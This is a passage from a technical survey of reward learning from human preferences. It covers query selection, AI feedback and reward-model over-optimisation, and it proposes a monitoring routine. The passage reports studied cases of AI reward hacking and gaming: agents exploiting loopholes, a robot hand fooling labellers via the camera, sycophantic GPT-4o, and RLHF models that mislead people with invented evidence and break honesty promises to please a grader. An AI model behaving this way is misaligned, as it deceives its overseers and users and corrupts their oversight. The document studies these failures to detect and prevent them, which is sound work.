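| The first path stays further from a person, the second from a laptop | 90% | 50% | 10% | 0.35 bits |
| The two paths are almost identical | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| The second path spills the coffee | 95% | 90% | 95% | 0.01 bits |

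The top two pairs both have an average prediction of 50%, but only the first is worth asking a person about. The networks disagree on it, so either answer will show that at least one of them is wrong. In the second pair, the paths are nearly identical and all three networks predict 50%, so the answer wouldn't help tell which network is more accurate.

*Information gain* puts a number on this. Let H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which measures in bits how unpredictable an answer with probability p is. The gain from a question is

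H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

For the top pair, this is H(0.5) minus the average of H(0.9), H(0.5) and H(0.1), or 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 bits. The subtraction removes the uncertainty that comes from the person being unpredictable, which asking more questions can't reduce.

Choosing pairs by disagreement has given disappointing results with deep networks. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that it made performance worse on some tasks. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues found that it did no better than picking pairs at random and slowed reward model training, so they went back to a single network and random pairs.

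One plausible explanation is that the networks' predictions differ most in strange situations that a competent policy will never enter. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) favours pairs that combine high uncertainty with high predicted reward, and ranks candidates from everything the agent has done so far instead of from a small random batch. Singh and colleagues similarly asked about the images that looked most like successes. The UBP2 agent succeeded earlier than the alternatives on most of a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks. The labels were also simulated. The agent planned its practice around situations where its models' predictions were uncertain, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of questions.

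Networks can also agree with one another and be wrong, particularly if they all learned from the same flawed data. Disagreement can't detect that.

### Asking about what the demonstrations left unclear

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied this problem in *Asking Smarter Questions*. Their earlier system found the parts of a task that a person's demonstrations had neglected and asked the person to demonstrate again. The new system asks for comparisons instead, so people don't have to repeat something they already found difficult.

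The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the laptop, the distance to the person and how upright the mug is. The robot tracks a range of plausible values for each weight. Suppose someone demonstrates carrying coffee ten times, always keeping the mug upright but paying no attention to how close it comes to people. Some of those paths will pass close to a person by accident, and the robot may infer that closeness is good. An ordinary system starts from that inference and uses its first questions to correct it.

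The new system sorts the features into three groups before asking any questions. It keeps what it inferred about features that the demonstrations covered well. For neglected features, it discards what it inferred and treats every weight as equally plausible. For features that a language model classifies as irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple on the table, it assumes weights close to zero. The standard information-gain rule then selects questions about the neglected features without any change to the rule, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty is there. The system can also tell the person which features are uncertain and ask them to concentrate on those.

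In simulation, across 20 combinations of task and neglected features, the corrected beliefs improved the learned reward over standard question selection by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. Most of the benefit therefore comes early, so the method suits a home robot better than a laboratory with paid annotators.

The user study had 12 participants, each of whom tried all four combinations of corrected or ordinary beliefs, with or without an explanation. They answered ten questions on each of two versions of the coffee task. Corrected beliefs and explanations both helped, and each helped more when combined with the other. Partial eta squared, a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.92 for corrected beliefs and 0.87 for explanations, which is very large for a study of this kind. Participants also found the questions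 easier to answer with an explanation, although their rankings of the four combinations didn't show a clear preference for having one.

Parts of the study's design favoured the method. Merker and colleagues told participants what the robot was supposed to care about, and gave the system the correct list of neglected features instead of having it identify them. In the simulations, the system had to identify them itself, and it sometimes classed a well-taught feature as neglected and discarded good information.

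In simulation with one neglected feature, however, rewards learned with explanations improved over the first few questions and then got worse. Someone who concentrates only on the distance to the person can show that it matters, but not how much it matters compared with the laptop. One participant similarly complained of not being "sure how much to prioritize" the feature. Widening the focus once the robot has learned the neglected feature might solve this, but nobody has tested it with people.

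On a standard workload questionnaire, the average rating for physical demand was 3.8 among people who taught the robot by answering comparisons and 31.7 among people who corrected it by moving its arm. The second figure comes from a separate group of 12 people in the earlier project, so differences between the groups could explain some of the gap. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for corrections, but this difference was not statistically significant. It is reasonable to conclude that comparisons take less physical effort, but not that they take less mental effort.

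### Learning from unlabelled experience first

A reward model trained from scratch has to use the same few comparisons to learn both what a walking robot looks like and which way of walking people prefer. Recordings of a robot moving need no labels and are often plentiful, so several methods train on those first.

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, begin by training networks to predict where actions lead. For an action a in situation s, let M(s, a, s′) be the expected number of later visits to situation s′, with distant visits counting for less. The value of the action is then

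Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) × r(s′)

summed over all situations s′. Suppose that turning left leads to eight visits to the kitchen and two to the hall, while turning right leads to one and nine. If a few comparisons reveal that the kitchen is worth 1 and the hall 0, turning left is worth 8 and turning right is worth 1. The agent can work this out without any further practice.

The states an agent visits depend on what it does after its first action, so the networks learn these visits for a family of policies at once. A list of up to a few hundred numbers identifies each task and the policy that suits it. Training then only has to use the comparisons to find the right list, which is a much smaller problem than fitting a new network. It moves the list towards a summary of the clips that people preferred and away from a summary of those they rejected. A second stage adjusts the networks themselves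 to the task.

The main tests used 2,000 comparisons per task, all simulated from the true reward. On four tasks with a simulated two-legged walker, the method scored 763 on average, while the best of five earlier methods scored 254. On four tasks with a four-legged robot, the scores were 847 and 631. Using 200 comparisons instead of 2,000 lowered the score on the four-legged robot's tasks by only about 10%.

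The advantage was much smaller on three sets of recordings that people had labelled. The method scored 89 against 75 on one version of a task where a robot hand manipulates a pen, 70 against 76 on another, and 71 against 70 on pressing a button. These datasets also differ from the others in ways besides who labelled them, and Yang and colleagues suggest that one had too few recordings for good pretraining. Still, the large reductions in labelling were found with simulated annotators, so a project that expects to need a tenth of the usual labels should test the method with human annotators first.

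The unlabelled recordings also have to cover the places the agent needs to reach, because comparisons can't teach it how to get somewhere outside its experience. In one task, the agent had to reach the bottom right corner of a small arena, which rarely appeared in the recordings, and the method scored 6, compared with 927 for the top left corner.

### Reusing answers from earlier tasks

Many preferences carry over from one task to another. People usually like a robot arm to move directly and grip steadily, whether it is closing a drawer or opening a door. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this overlap to train robots on new tasks with no new human labels.

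One method reuses human comparisons from two or three earlier tasks, with 100 comparisons from each. From these, a network learns to describe the difference between the two clips in a pair in terms that mean the same thing across tasks. When the robot practises a new task, the system matches each new pair to labelled pairs that differ in a similar way and predicts the preference by a vote of their labels. It gives the prediction less weight if the vote is split or if the new pair looks unlike anything in the earlier data. The reward model from the earlier tasks also serves as a starting point for the new task.

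On simulated tasks, the resulting policies matched or sometimes beat policies trained on comparisons generated directly from the new task's true reward. When the earlier tasks used a different robot arm, performance dropped by 5 to 15 percentage points. An older method that learns how to adapt quickly did poorly, even with 100 extra labels on the new task. It was designed for thousands of labels on each of about ten tasks.

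The tasks were closely related, though. A walker learned to walk from comparisons of standing and running, and robot arms learned to stack blocks from comparisons of lifting and placing them. When there was only one earlier task, results also depended on which task it was. The method seems best suited to a company that regularly trains similar robots for similar work, because it can reuse a few hundred labels across many jobs. It can't supply a preference that didn't come up in the earlier tasks, such as keeping a knife pointed away from a cat.

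### Letting a model give the answers

In *AI feedback*, a language model or vision-language model replaces the human annotator. People write criteria for good behaviour, the model uses them to choose between two attempts, and the reward model is then trained on these choices with the same comparison loss as before. The model can judge as many pairs as needed at any time, but the quality of its judgments depends heavily on the subject. The robot evaluators that missed most cases of lost progress show why that quality shouldn't be assumed.

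An answering model doesn't even need real attempts to compare. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed their system, EARS, for tasks where trial runs are slow or dangerous, such as setting insulin doses. It produces a reward function without running the environment once:

1. Two language models hold a structured conversation, one as a person with a stake in the task and the other as a facilitator. They agree on a short list of things to measure and write code for each.
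2. They also estimate the lowest and highest total that each measure could reach over an attempt.
3. The software invents outcomes by picking random totals within those ranges.
4. It finds the pair of outcomes whose ranking is most uncertain given the answers so far, considering only pairs that differ in at most two measures.
5. A person or a model chooses the better outcome, and the software updates the weights. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat.

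Suppose the measures are hours of dangerously low blood sugar and the cost of treatment. One outcome has 10 hours and costs $400, and the other has 12 hours and costs $250. Someone who chooses the first values avoiding two hours at more than $150, or more than $75 per hour. If they switch to the second when the difference in cost rises to $400, they value avoiding each hour at less than $200. These two answers narrow the weight on each hour to between $75 and $200 without requiring a patient or a simulator.

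In the most practical version, a language model answers the questions using a written description of the objective. Each reward's score measures how closely its ranking of 500 simulated attempts matched the true reward's ranking, where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relation. For an insulin objective that put health first, EARS scored 0.85, while a reward that a language model wrote directly from the same description scored 0.27. For an objective that gave more weight to cost, EARS scored 0.89 and the directly written reward scored 0.79. EARS did better in nearly all the other cases, but worse on one of the two driving objectives. It also needs many more calls to the language model.

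These scores show that asking a model many small questions can work better than asking it for a whole formula. The researchers didn't train any policies on the resulting rewards, so we don't know whether those rewards train good policies. Every answer came from a program or a language model, and people might find it hard to judge invented outcomes, some of which could never happen. A language model also wrote the descriptions from the true reward, and someone with only a vague idea of the objective may write worse ones.

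### How often models agree with experts

Models are worse at standing in for people when good work is hard to define. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested this on proposals for AI safety research. A model reads two proposals and picks the one it thinks an experienced researcher scored higher. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement rate among the researchers themselves. Every other model scored within the range that chance could produce, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the strongest general agents at the time.

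The test has only 92 pairs, so each model's score could be off by about 10 percentage points. The human figure is also approximate, because the two proposals in a pair often had different reviewers and Baig and colleagues had to simulate a second opinion by combining scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

If the expert label is correct and mistakes are independent, a researcher's answer, which is right 77% of the time, carries 0.22 bits of information, while the model's, which is right 60% of the time, carries 0.03. It would therefore take about eight answers from the model to match one from a researcher. Using the model might still be cheaper, given how little each of its answers costs.

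But the models' mistakes aren't independent, so a reward model trained on a million of their labels would learn their biases accurately. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' predictions by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. This seemed to drive 42% of their judgments when both proposals came from the same question, and 5% when the proposals came from different questions.

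Research proposals are an extreme case, and these figures are weak evidence of whether a model can tell a folded shirt from a crumpled one. Agreement between people also depends on the question. In the driving study by Kazantzidis and colleagues, the two labellers agreed far more often about safety than about driving quality. A project should therefore measure agreement on its own task before it relies on a model's labels.

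### Writing criteria and auditing the answers

When a model does the labelling, people still have to decide what it should look for. Most models in the research-proposal test did better with the scoring guide the human researchers had used than with no guidance. Adding examples of the researchers' judgments to the guide helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest this is because they often picked up simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

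Someone also has to check the answers against human ones, which take a long time to collect when the subject is hard. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals. Four worked on each set, alone for 90 minutes and then in pairs for an hour of discussion, for a total of 90 hours of researcher time over all nine sets. Filtering for strong confidence and a clear difference in score left 166 pairs of proposals, and a limit on how often any one proposal could appear cut these to 92.

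The discussion was useful only when combined with a filter for strong confidence. Across all judgments, researchers agreed with colleagues outside their discussion on 53% of pairs beforehand, barely better than chance, and 49% afterwards. Among judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. Asking annotators how sure they are takes a few seconds and may improve a dataset more than another round of labels. However, researchers were strongly confident in only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion.

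An audit for an ordinary project can be much smaller. At least two people label each pair in a random sample without seeing the model's answers. Each pair needs more than one label because the model is unlikely to agree with people more often than they agree with each other. With 100 pairs, an agreement rate near 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and with 400 pairs the margin is about 5. Asking the model each question twice, with the order reversed, tests for order bias and takes no human time. The audit has to continue during training because an improving policy produces behaviour that was not in the first sample.

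Reading the disagreements is at least as useful as counting them. Baig and colleagues read the models' written justifications and found that the models focused too much on the original question, even though the instructions told them to ignore it. Removing the question from the models' input raised accuracy on 18 affected pairs by 17 percentage points.

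## Checking whether the agent is exploiting the learned reward

A reward model can agree with people on nearly every clip in a test set and still train a bad policy. Suppose it overrates one rare kind of behaviour. In a random sample of clips, that mistake hardly changes the average accuracy. But training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so the agent can end up doing mostly what the model overrates. This is called *over-optimisation*. Past some point, further training raises the predicted reward but lowers the quality that the reward was supposed to measure.

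*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) discusses several ways this can happen. One is noise. If a score is the true quality plus a random error, choosing the highest score partly means favoring answers with large positive errors. When the errors vary as much as the quality does, and both follow a normal distribution, answers that score 2 points above the mean are on average only 1 point above it in quality. This noise makes the improvement smaller than predicted, but it doesn't make quality fall.

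Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy behaving in ways the labels didn't cover. If longer answers were better in all the labelled examples, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The predicted reward rises whether or not the answers improve, so it has to be compared with an independent check, such as a hidden game score or a fresh human evaluation. If the predicted reward rises while the independent check falls, the agent may be exploiting the reward model.

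### Labels that stop too early

Christiano and colleagues saw agents exploit the learned reward in 2017 when they collected all the labels at the start of training. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. Their explanation is that the agent encounters different situations as it learns, so a reward model fitted to the early ones captures only part of the true reward. This fits the Pong result, since a beginner loses many points and wins few.

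A year later, Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a reward model that had already trained a good agent could be reused without further labels. They froze the reward model from the best run in each of their nine Atari games and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This did not produce a significantly better agent in any game, even though a finished reward model should be easier to learn from than one that is still changing. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse because it found loopholes that dramatically raised the predicted reward while the game score plummeted.

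Loopholes don't last as long when labels arrive throughout training. Once the agent exploits one often, clips of the exploit appear among the pairs to be judged, the annotator rejects them, and the reward model learns to score them lower. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen. With continuing labels, the predicted reward sometimes rose temporarily while the game score dropped, especially when the labels contained errors.

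### When the exploit fools the judge

Fresh labels only help if the person giving them can see what is wrong. In most of the Atari runs, the labels came from a program that read the true score, so misleading appearances couldn't affect them. But people judging the robot hand thought it was grasping an object when, according to OpenAI, it had only moved between the object and the camera. Further comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced this behavior, since people would have kept preferring it.

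The researchers solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help the labellers judge depth. Adding a second camera or requiring the robot to lift the object would also work. A held-out evaluation needs similar safeguards, because evaluators who watch through the camera that misled the labellers will confirm the labellers' mistake.

### A formula for over-optimisation

Measuring how quality changes during over-optimisation takes far more human labels than most projects can afford. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of language-model answers, then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

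They used two kinds of optimisation. In *best-of-n*, the policy writes n answers and the small reward model picks one. The other was ordinary reinforcement learning with PPO. To express how far each had moved the policy, they used the *KL divergence*, which is zero if the new policy gives every answer the same probability as the original and grows as the two diverge. For best-of-n it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

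With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α sets how quickly quality improves at first and β sets how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. Both depend on the reward model and its data. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/2β, where it reaches α²/4β. Taking α = 1 and β = 0.3 as an illustration gives this curve, in standard deviations of the gold score:

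| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The small model's own score rises down the whole table, roughly in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions held when they checked it with 60,000.

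One of their test questions was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The small model picked "A sponge" from ten answers, but from a hundred it picked a muddled sentence about a tornado. It scored the tornado answer 0.90 and the sponge 0.23, while the gold model scored them −0.34 and 0.48. Results for single questions don't follow the curve neatly, though, and the small model's pick from 30,000 answers was a reasonable one about a pothole.

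For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7. Reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so knowing a safe distance for one method doesn't help much in choosing one for the other.

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't help, but training on four times as many new ones helped substantially. A larger policy gained less from the reward model but did not over-optimise more, and its score peaked at almost the same distance. Many developers add a penalty on KL divergence to the reward. In these experiments, the penalty acted like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, although Gao and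 colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

They also used the formula to estimate the value of fresh labels. If training covers the same total distance in k rounds, each with a new reward model, the final score rises by βd log k. In the reinforcement learning example, using two rounds instead of one would add 0.5 × 2.7 × 0.69 = 0.94. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and it can't hold as rounds get ever shorter, so it supports relabelling in general more than any particular number.

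The main limitation is that the experiments treat the gold model as correct by definition. They measure how a learned reward departs from its labels but can't detect when those labels differ from what people want, so the curve would show nothing wrong with the robot hand.

### What later work added

Methods such as DPO have no separate reward model, but they over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the over-optimisation formula from reinforcement learning to these methods, measuring quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers. The formula had half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length during training did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

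Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the best possible improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of K and log M limits the result. Raising K far above log M only adds a risk of over-optimisation, while leaving it far below wastes labels. Because of the logarithm, ten times as many comparisons justify at most about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only a quarter.

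Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. With error-free labels, it explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in the best score. It fitted slightly less well when they made a third of the labels wrong. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well for the smallest reward model, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the diminishing returns. They list tests with human preferences and actual policy training as future work.

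### Success and failure can rise together

Developers typically trust a robot reward model if it separates successes from failures and the success rate improves during training. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a kind of failure that both checks miss.

A simulated robot had to open the middle of several drawers. Before training with a learned reward model called Robometer, its policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training the same policy with the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. A second reward model had the same effect as Robometer. On a physical arm, the original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of attempts, and the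 policies trained with Robometer did so in 24.2%.

Robometer's overall accuracy looked good because most failed attempts were easy to recognise. Given a random success and a random failure from the original policy, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely better than chance. Only about a sixth of the failures were of this kind.

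The reason training makes both outcomes more common is visible in a formula for the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The new probability of an outcome is proportional to

old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is now the strength of the penalty. Suppose the robot succeeds in 17% of attempts, opens the wrong drawer in 14% and achieves little in the other 69%, and the reward model scores these outcomes at 0.70, 0.65 and 0.20. With β = 0.5, success rises to 31% and wrong drawers to 23%. The reward model ranks success first, as it should, but both outcomes grow at the expense of the attempts that achieve little.

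An outcome becomes more common during training if the learned reward scores it above the outcomes it can replace. Luo and colleagues test for this using only recordings of the untrained policy. They sort the recordings into successes, particular kinds of failure and everything else, then compare the average scores. Before training on a second task, stacking a cube, they predicted which of three arrangements Robometer would get wrong. After training, stacks of the wrong cube had risen from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and had not risen in the other two. The check gave the right answer in all nine of their studies.

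One fix is to redraw each attempt with the objects that the instruction doesn't mention back in their starting positions, and to score those images instead. An attempt that opened only the wrong drawer then looks as if nothing happened. With this reward, success rose by 14.1 points, and wrong-drawer failures also rose, by 1.9 points. The method needs no labels, but it needs a simulator or another way to redraw the scene.

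### Feedback that rewards pleasing people

A language model that talks to users can exploit the learned reward by giving answers that people like for the wrong reason. One example is *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

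An extra reward can do this even if nobody changes the old one. Suppose the main reward model scores a frank answer at 0.7 and a flattering one at 0.5, while the predicted user rating is 0.5 for the frank answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. Once the ratings receive more than a third of the weight in the combined score, the flattering answer scores higher and training favours it.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations found no problem, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation for the release measured sycophancy. A trial that measures whether users like the model can't detect sycophancy, because it uses the same measure as the reward.

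In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on rewards that stood in for human approval, then had people judge the answers within a few minutes. Approval went up, but the models did not get better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often than before the training, by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 points on programming problems. Although nobody had trained the models to deceive, they supported wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read. Under a time limit, a convincing wrong answer gets as much reward as a right one and may be easier for a model to produce. Because the weakness is in the reviewer's judgment, it affects a program that imitates a hurried reviewer as much as a reward model trained on that reviewer's labels.

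Luo and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues that used the formula from the drawer experiment to explain how training on human feedback amplifies sycophancy. The study confirmed the predicted direction of the effect with best-of-n selection.

### Models that learn what their grader wants

An agent can exploit a reward without representing it. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking (taking unintended actions that score highly) from *reward-seeking* (reasoning about what would score highly and acting on it). A game-playing agent that steers a boat in circles to collect points is hacking its reward but has no concept of a grader. A language model that leaves the unit tests alone only because a grader would probably notice tampering is reward-seeking without hacking.

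Ordinary tests can't distinguish a reward-seeking model from a well-behaved one when the grader rewards what the developers want. To distinguish them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as blog posts and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then measured how far the model's code followed the grader's supposed preference. The documents had to give users the opposite preference because earlier experiments had described only one party's preference, and models inferred that the other parties shared it.

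They applied this to several stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, models from later stages favored the grader more over users, developers or the law. The results changed comparatively little between stages when the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties.

The most striking result comes from a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise in 87% of attempts when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and in 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. An early version broke it in 40% and 24% of attempts, respectively. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the behavior the grader rewarded from 33 to 86 percentage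 points.

These results concern programmed rewards, because the grader in the documents was an automatic code checker. The researchers' definition of a grader also includes reward models, which a model could learn to anticipate too, but the experiments don't test this. The o3 versions come from a single run and are not the released model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its training with automatic checkers, and did not find the effect. Such training therefore does not always produce reward-seeking.

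In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL*, a post about a toy model, presents the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. To see how this could happen, suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. A habit that suits only one kind gets 1,000 chances to be reinforced. With 1,000 kinds of task, it gets 10. A strategy that works on every kind, such as working out what the grader rewards, gets 10,000 chances in both cases.

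In the toy model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training is varied enough. The argument doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, so it should apply to both learned and programmed rewards. This is a difficulty for developers, who usually vary the training to correct narrow tricks.

### A monitoring routine

How much checking a project needs depends on how it uses the reward model's score. Liang and colleagues point out that choosing among finished attempts only requires the reward model to rank them correctly, whereas training on the score gives the policy a chance to exploit every error in it.

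Some checks can be done before training. The one by Luo and colleagues needs only a few hundred attempts by the starting policy. For language models, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a method from population genetics to forecast how a behaviour will spread, based on how common it is at the start and how far its reward exceeds that of the alternatives. If a habit appears in 2% of answers and its log-odds rise by 0.01 with each batch of training, it will appear in half of them after about 390 batches. After fitting one constant on a single run, the developers predicted the gains from individual parts of the reward across 318 runs, and their forecasts had a correlation of 0.79 with the results. They used such forecasts to filter the data and change the reward before habits like unnecessary formatting could spread.

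During training, a reasonable schedule looks like this:

| What to measure | How often | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward and KL divergence from the starting policy | Continuously | The reward jumps suddenly, or the divergence passes the point where quality peaked in an earlier run |
| Success on about 200 new attempts, judged by people whose answers never train the reward model | After each tenth of the planned training | Success falls while the predicted reward rises |
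| Rates of specific faults, such as wrong objects, flattery or invented evidence | At the same checks | A rate rises, even if success rises too |
| Agreement between the reward model and new labels on the policy's highest-scoring behaviour | With every batch of labels | Agreement falls towards chance |

The evaluators should be able to check more than the labellers could, for example with another camera, more time or the means to run the code. They shouldn't know which stage of training an attempt came from. Mixing in attempts by the starting policy shows whether their standards have shifted. With 200 attempts per check, a fall from 70% to 60% is about twice the standard error. With 50, it is about one standard error, too little to act on.

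After a single bad result, the project should take a second sample, because Ibarz and colleagues saw drops that were only temporary. If the second sample confirms the drop, training should stop while someone reviews the attempts with the highest predicted reward. If the labellers reject those attempts when they see them, the reward model is wrong, and new labels on that behaviour should correct it. If the labellers like them and only the better-informed evaluators object, more labels of the same kind will make things worse, so the project has to first improve what the labellers see or the instructions they follow, then redo the affected labels. In both cases, training should resume from a version of the policy saved before the drop, and only after the new reward model gives the known exploits low scores.

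A team that can't collect more labels can keep the version that did best in the independent checks, but that version's score will tend to be too high. If ten versions each have a true success rate of 70% and each is tested on 200 attempts, the best score will be about 75% by luck alone. Testing the chosen version on a fresh set of attempts gives a fairer estimate.

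## Estimating human time, equipment and computing costs

An estimate of human time that counts only training labels can leave out most of the work. Under the monitoring schedule above, a team judges 200 attempts after each tenth of the training. These 2,000 judgments are not used to train the agent, and at ten seconds each they take 5.6 hours. The 900 comparisons that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip took less than one hour.

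### What to count

For one task, human time in hours is

set-up + N × t / 3600 + checking and repairs

where N is the number of judgments and t is the time for each in seconds. A budget for several tasks also has to separate costs by how often they recur:

total cost = F + K × (P + N × c)

Here K is the number of tasks. F is everything the team pays for once, such as labelling software or a robot. P is what each task costs regardless of the number of labels, including instructions, training runs and evaluation. The cost of one usable label is

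c = w × t / (3600 × u)

where w is the hourly wage and u is the share of questions that people can answer.

The driving study by Kazantzidis and colleagues gives realistic values for t and u. A comparison with safety reasons took 7.88 seconds on average. Two people went through the same 600 questions, and both skipped 172 (29%), often because the learned simulator had produced a garbled clip or the case was ambiguous. At $31 an hour, with u = 0.71, a usable answer costs about 9.6 cents, and 500 cost $48. Individual times had a standard deviation of 5.8 seconds, so timing 50 answers in a pilot would give the average with a standard error of about 10%.

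The $31 is the average hourly pay for people who train AI systems in early 2026, according to *AI Trainer Salary* by Mercor, a company that recruits them. Mercor estimated that the top tenth earn more than $100. Experts cost more. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor's website listed an average of $86 an hour for its own contractors, who grade AI systems' work on tasks such as legal briefs and financial memos. Fortune also noted that rates in the job listings ran from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. These sums go to the workers, so a company that buys labels through a vendor also pays the vendor's margin. The budgets below use $31 for ordinary labellers, $86 for experts and an assumed $100 for engineers.

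### Time and equipment for each kind of supervision

The table uses measured figures from the studies discussed so far and from a study of robot demonstrations described below. Entries marked "Time a pilot" have no measured figure, so a project should measure these itself.

| Supervision | Skill needed | Time per item | Typical count | Equipment | What carries over to the next task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
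| Hand-written reward | Programming and reward design | 2 hours for the backflip | One function, about four versions | Simulator data, or sensors on a real robot | Sensors and some code |
| Demonstrations | Operating the robot, or doing the expert's job | 8–14 seconds for short two-armed tasks | 50 for a short task, 120 hours for folding clothes | Remote-control rig | The rig, and recordings for pretraining |
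| Corrections | The same, plus constant attention | Rounds of 1–1.5 hours, with a person in control for 15–30% of the time | Three or four rounds | The same rig, with a way to take over | The rig and some of the recordings |
| Comparisons | Recognising better behaviour | 3–5 seconds for short clips, 7 for driving | 500–5,500 | Labelling software | The software, and the reward model if tasks are similar |
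| Success labels | Recognising success | 1.7 seconds for a driving frame | 80 photographs and 25–75 answers, or 2,205 frames | Camera and labelling software | The software |
| Step labels | Checking each step | Time a pilot | 10,000–800,000 for a whole dataset | Transcripts divided into steps | A reward model for similar problems |

The counts come from tasks of very different difficulty, so they can't show which method needs the fewest labels. They are starting points for N, which a team can revise after seeing how quickly its own agent learns.

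The missing time matters most for step labels because there are so many of them. If checking a step takes ten seconds, 800,000 labels take about 2,200 hours, which costs $69,000 at $31 an hour and $191,000 at $86. *How to scope an RLHF data program*, from the labelling company OpenTrain, sensibly advises paying for step labels only when the correctness of intermediate steps is the bottleneck.

Asking labellers to rank several answers at once can lower the cost per comparison. According to the same guide, labellers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers yields six comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. Because these comparisons overlap, 36 of them provide less information than 36 separate judgments, but the labeller reads only nine answers instead of 72.

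### A budget for a simulated behaviour

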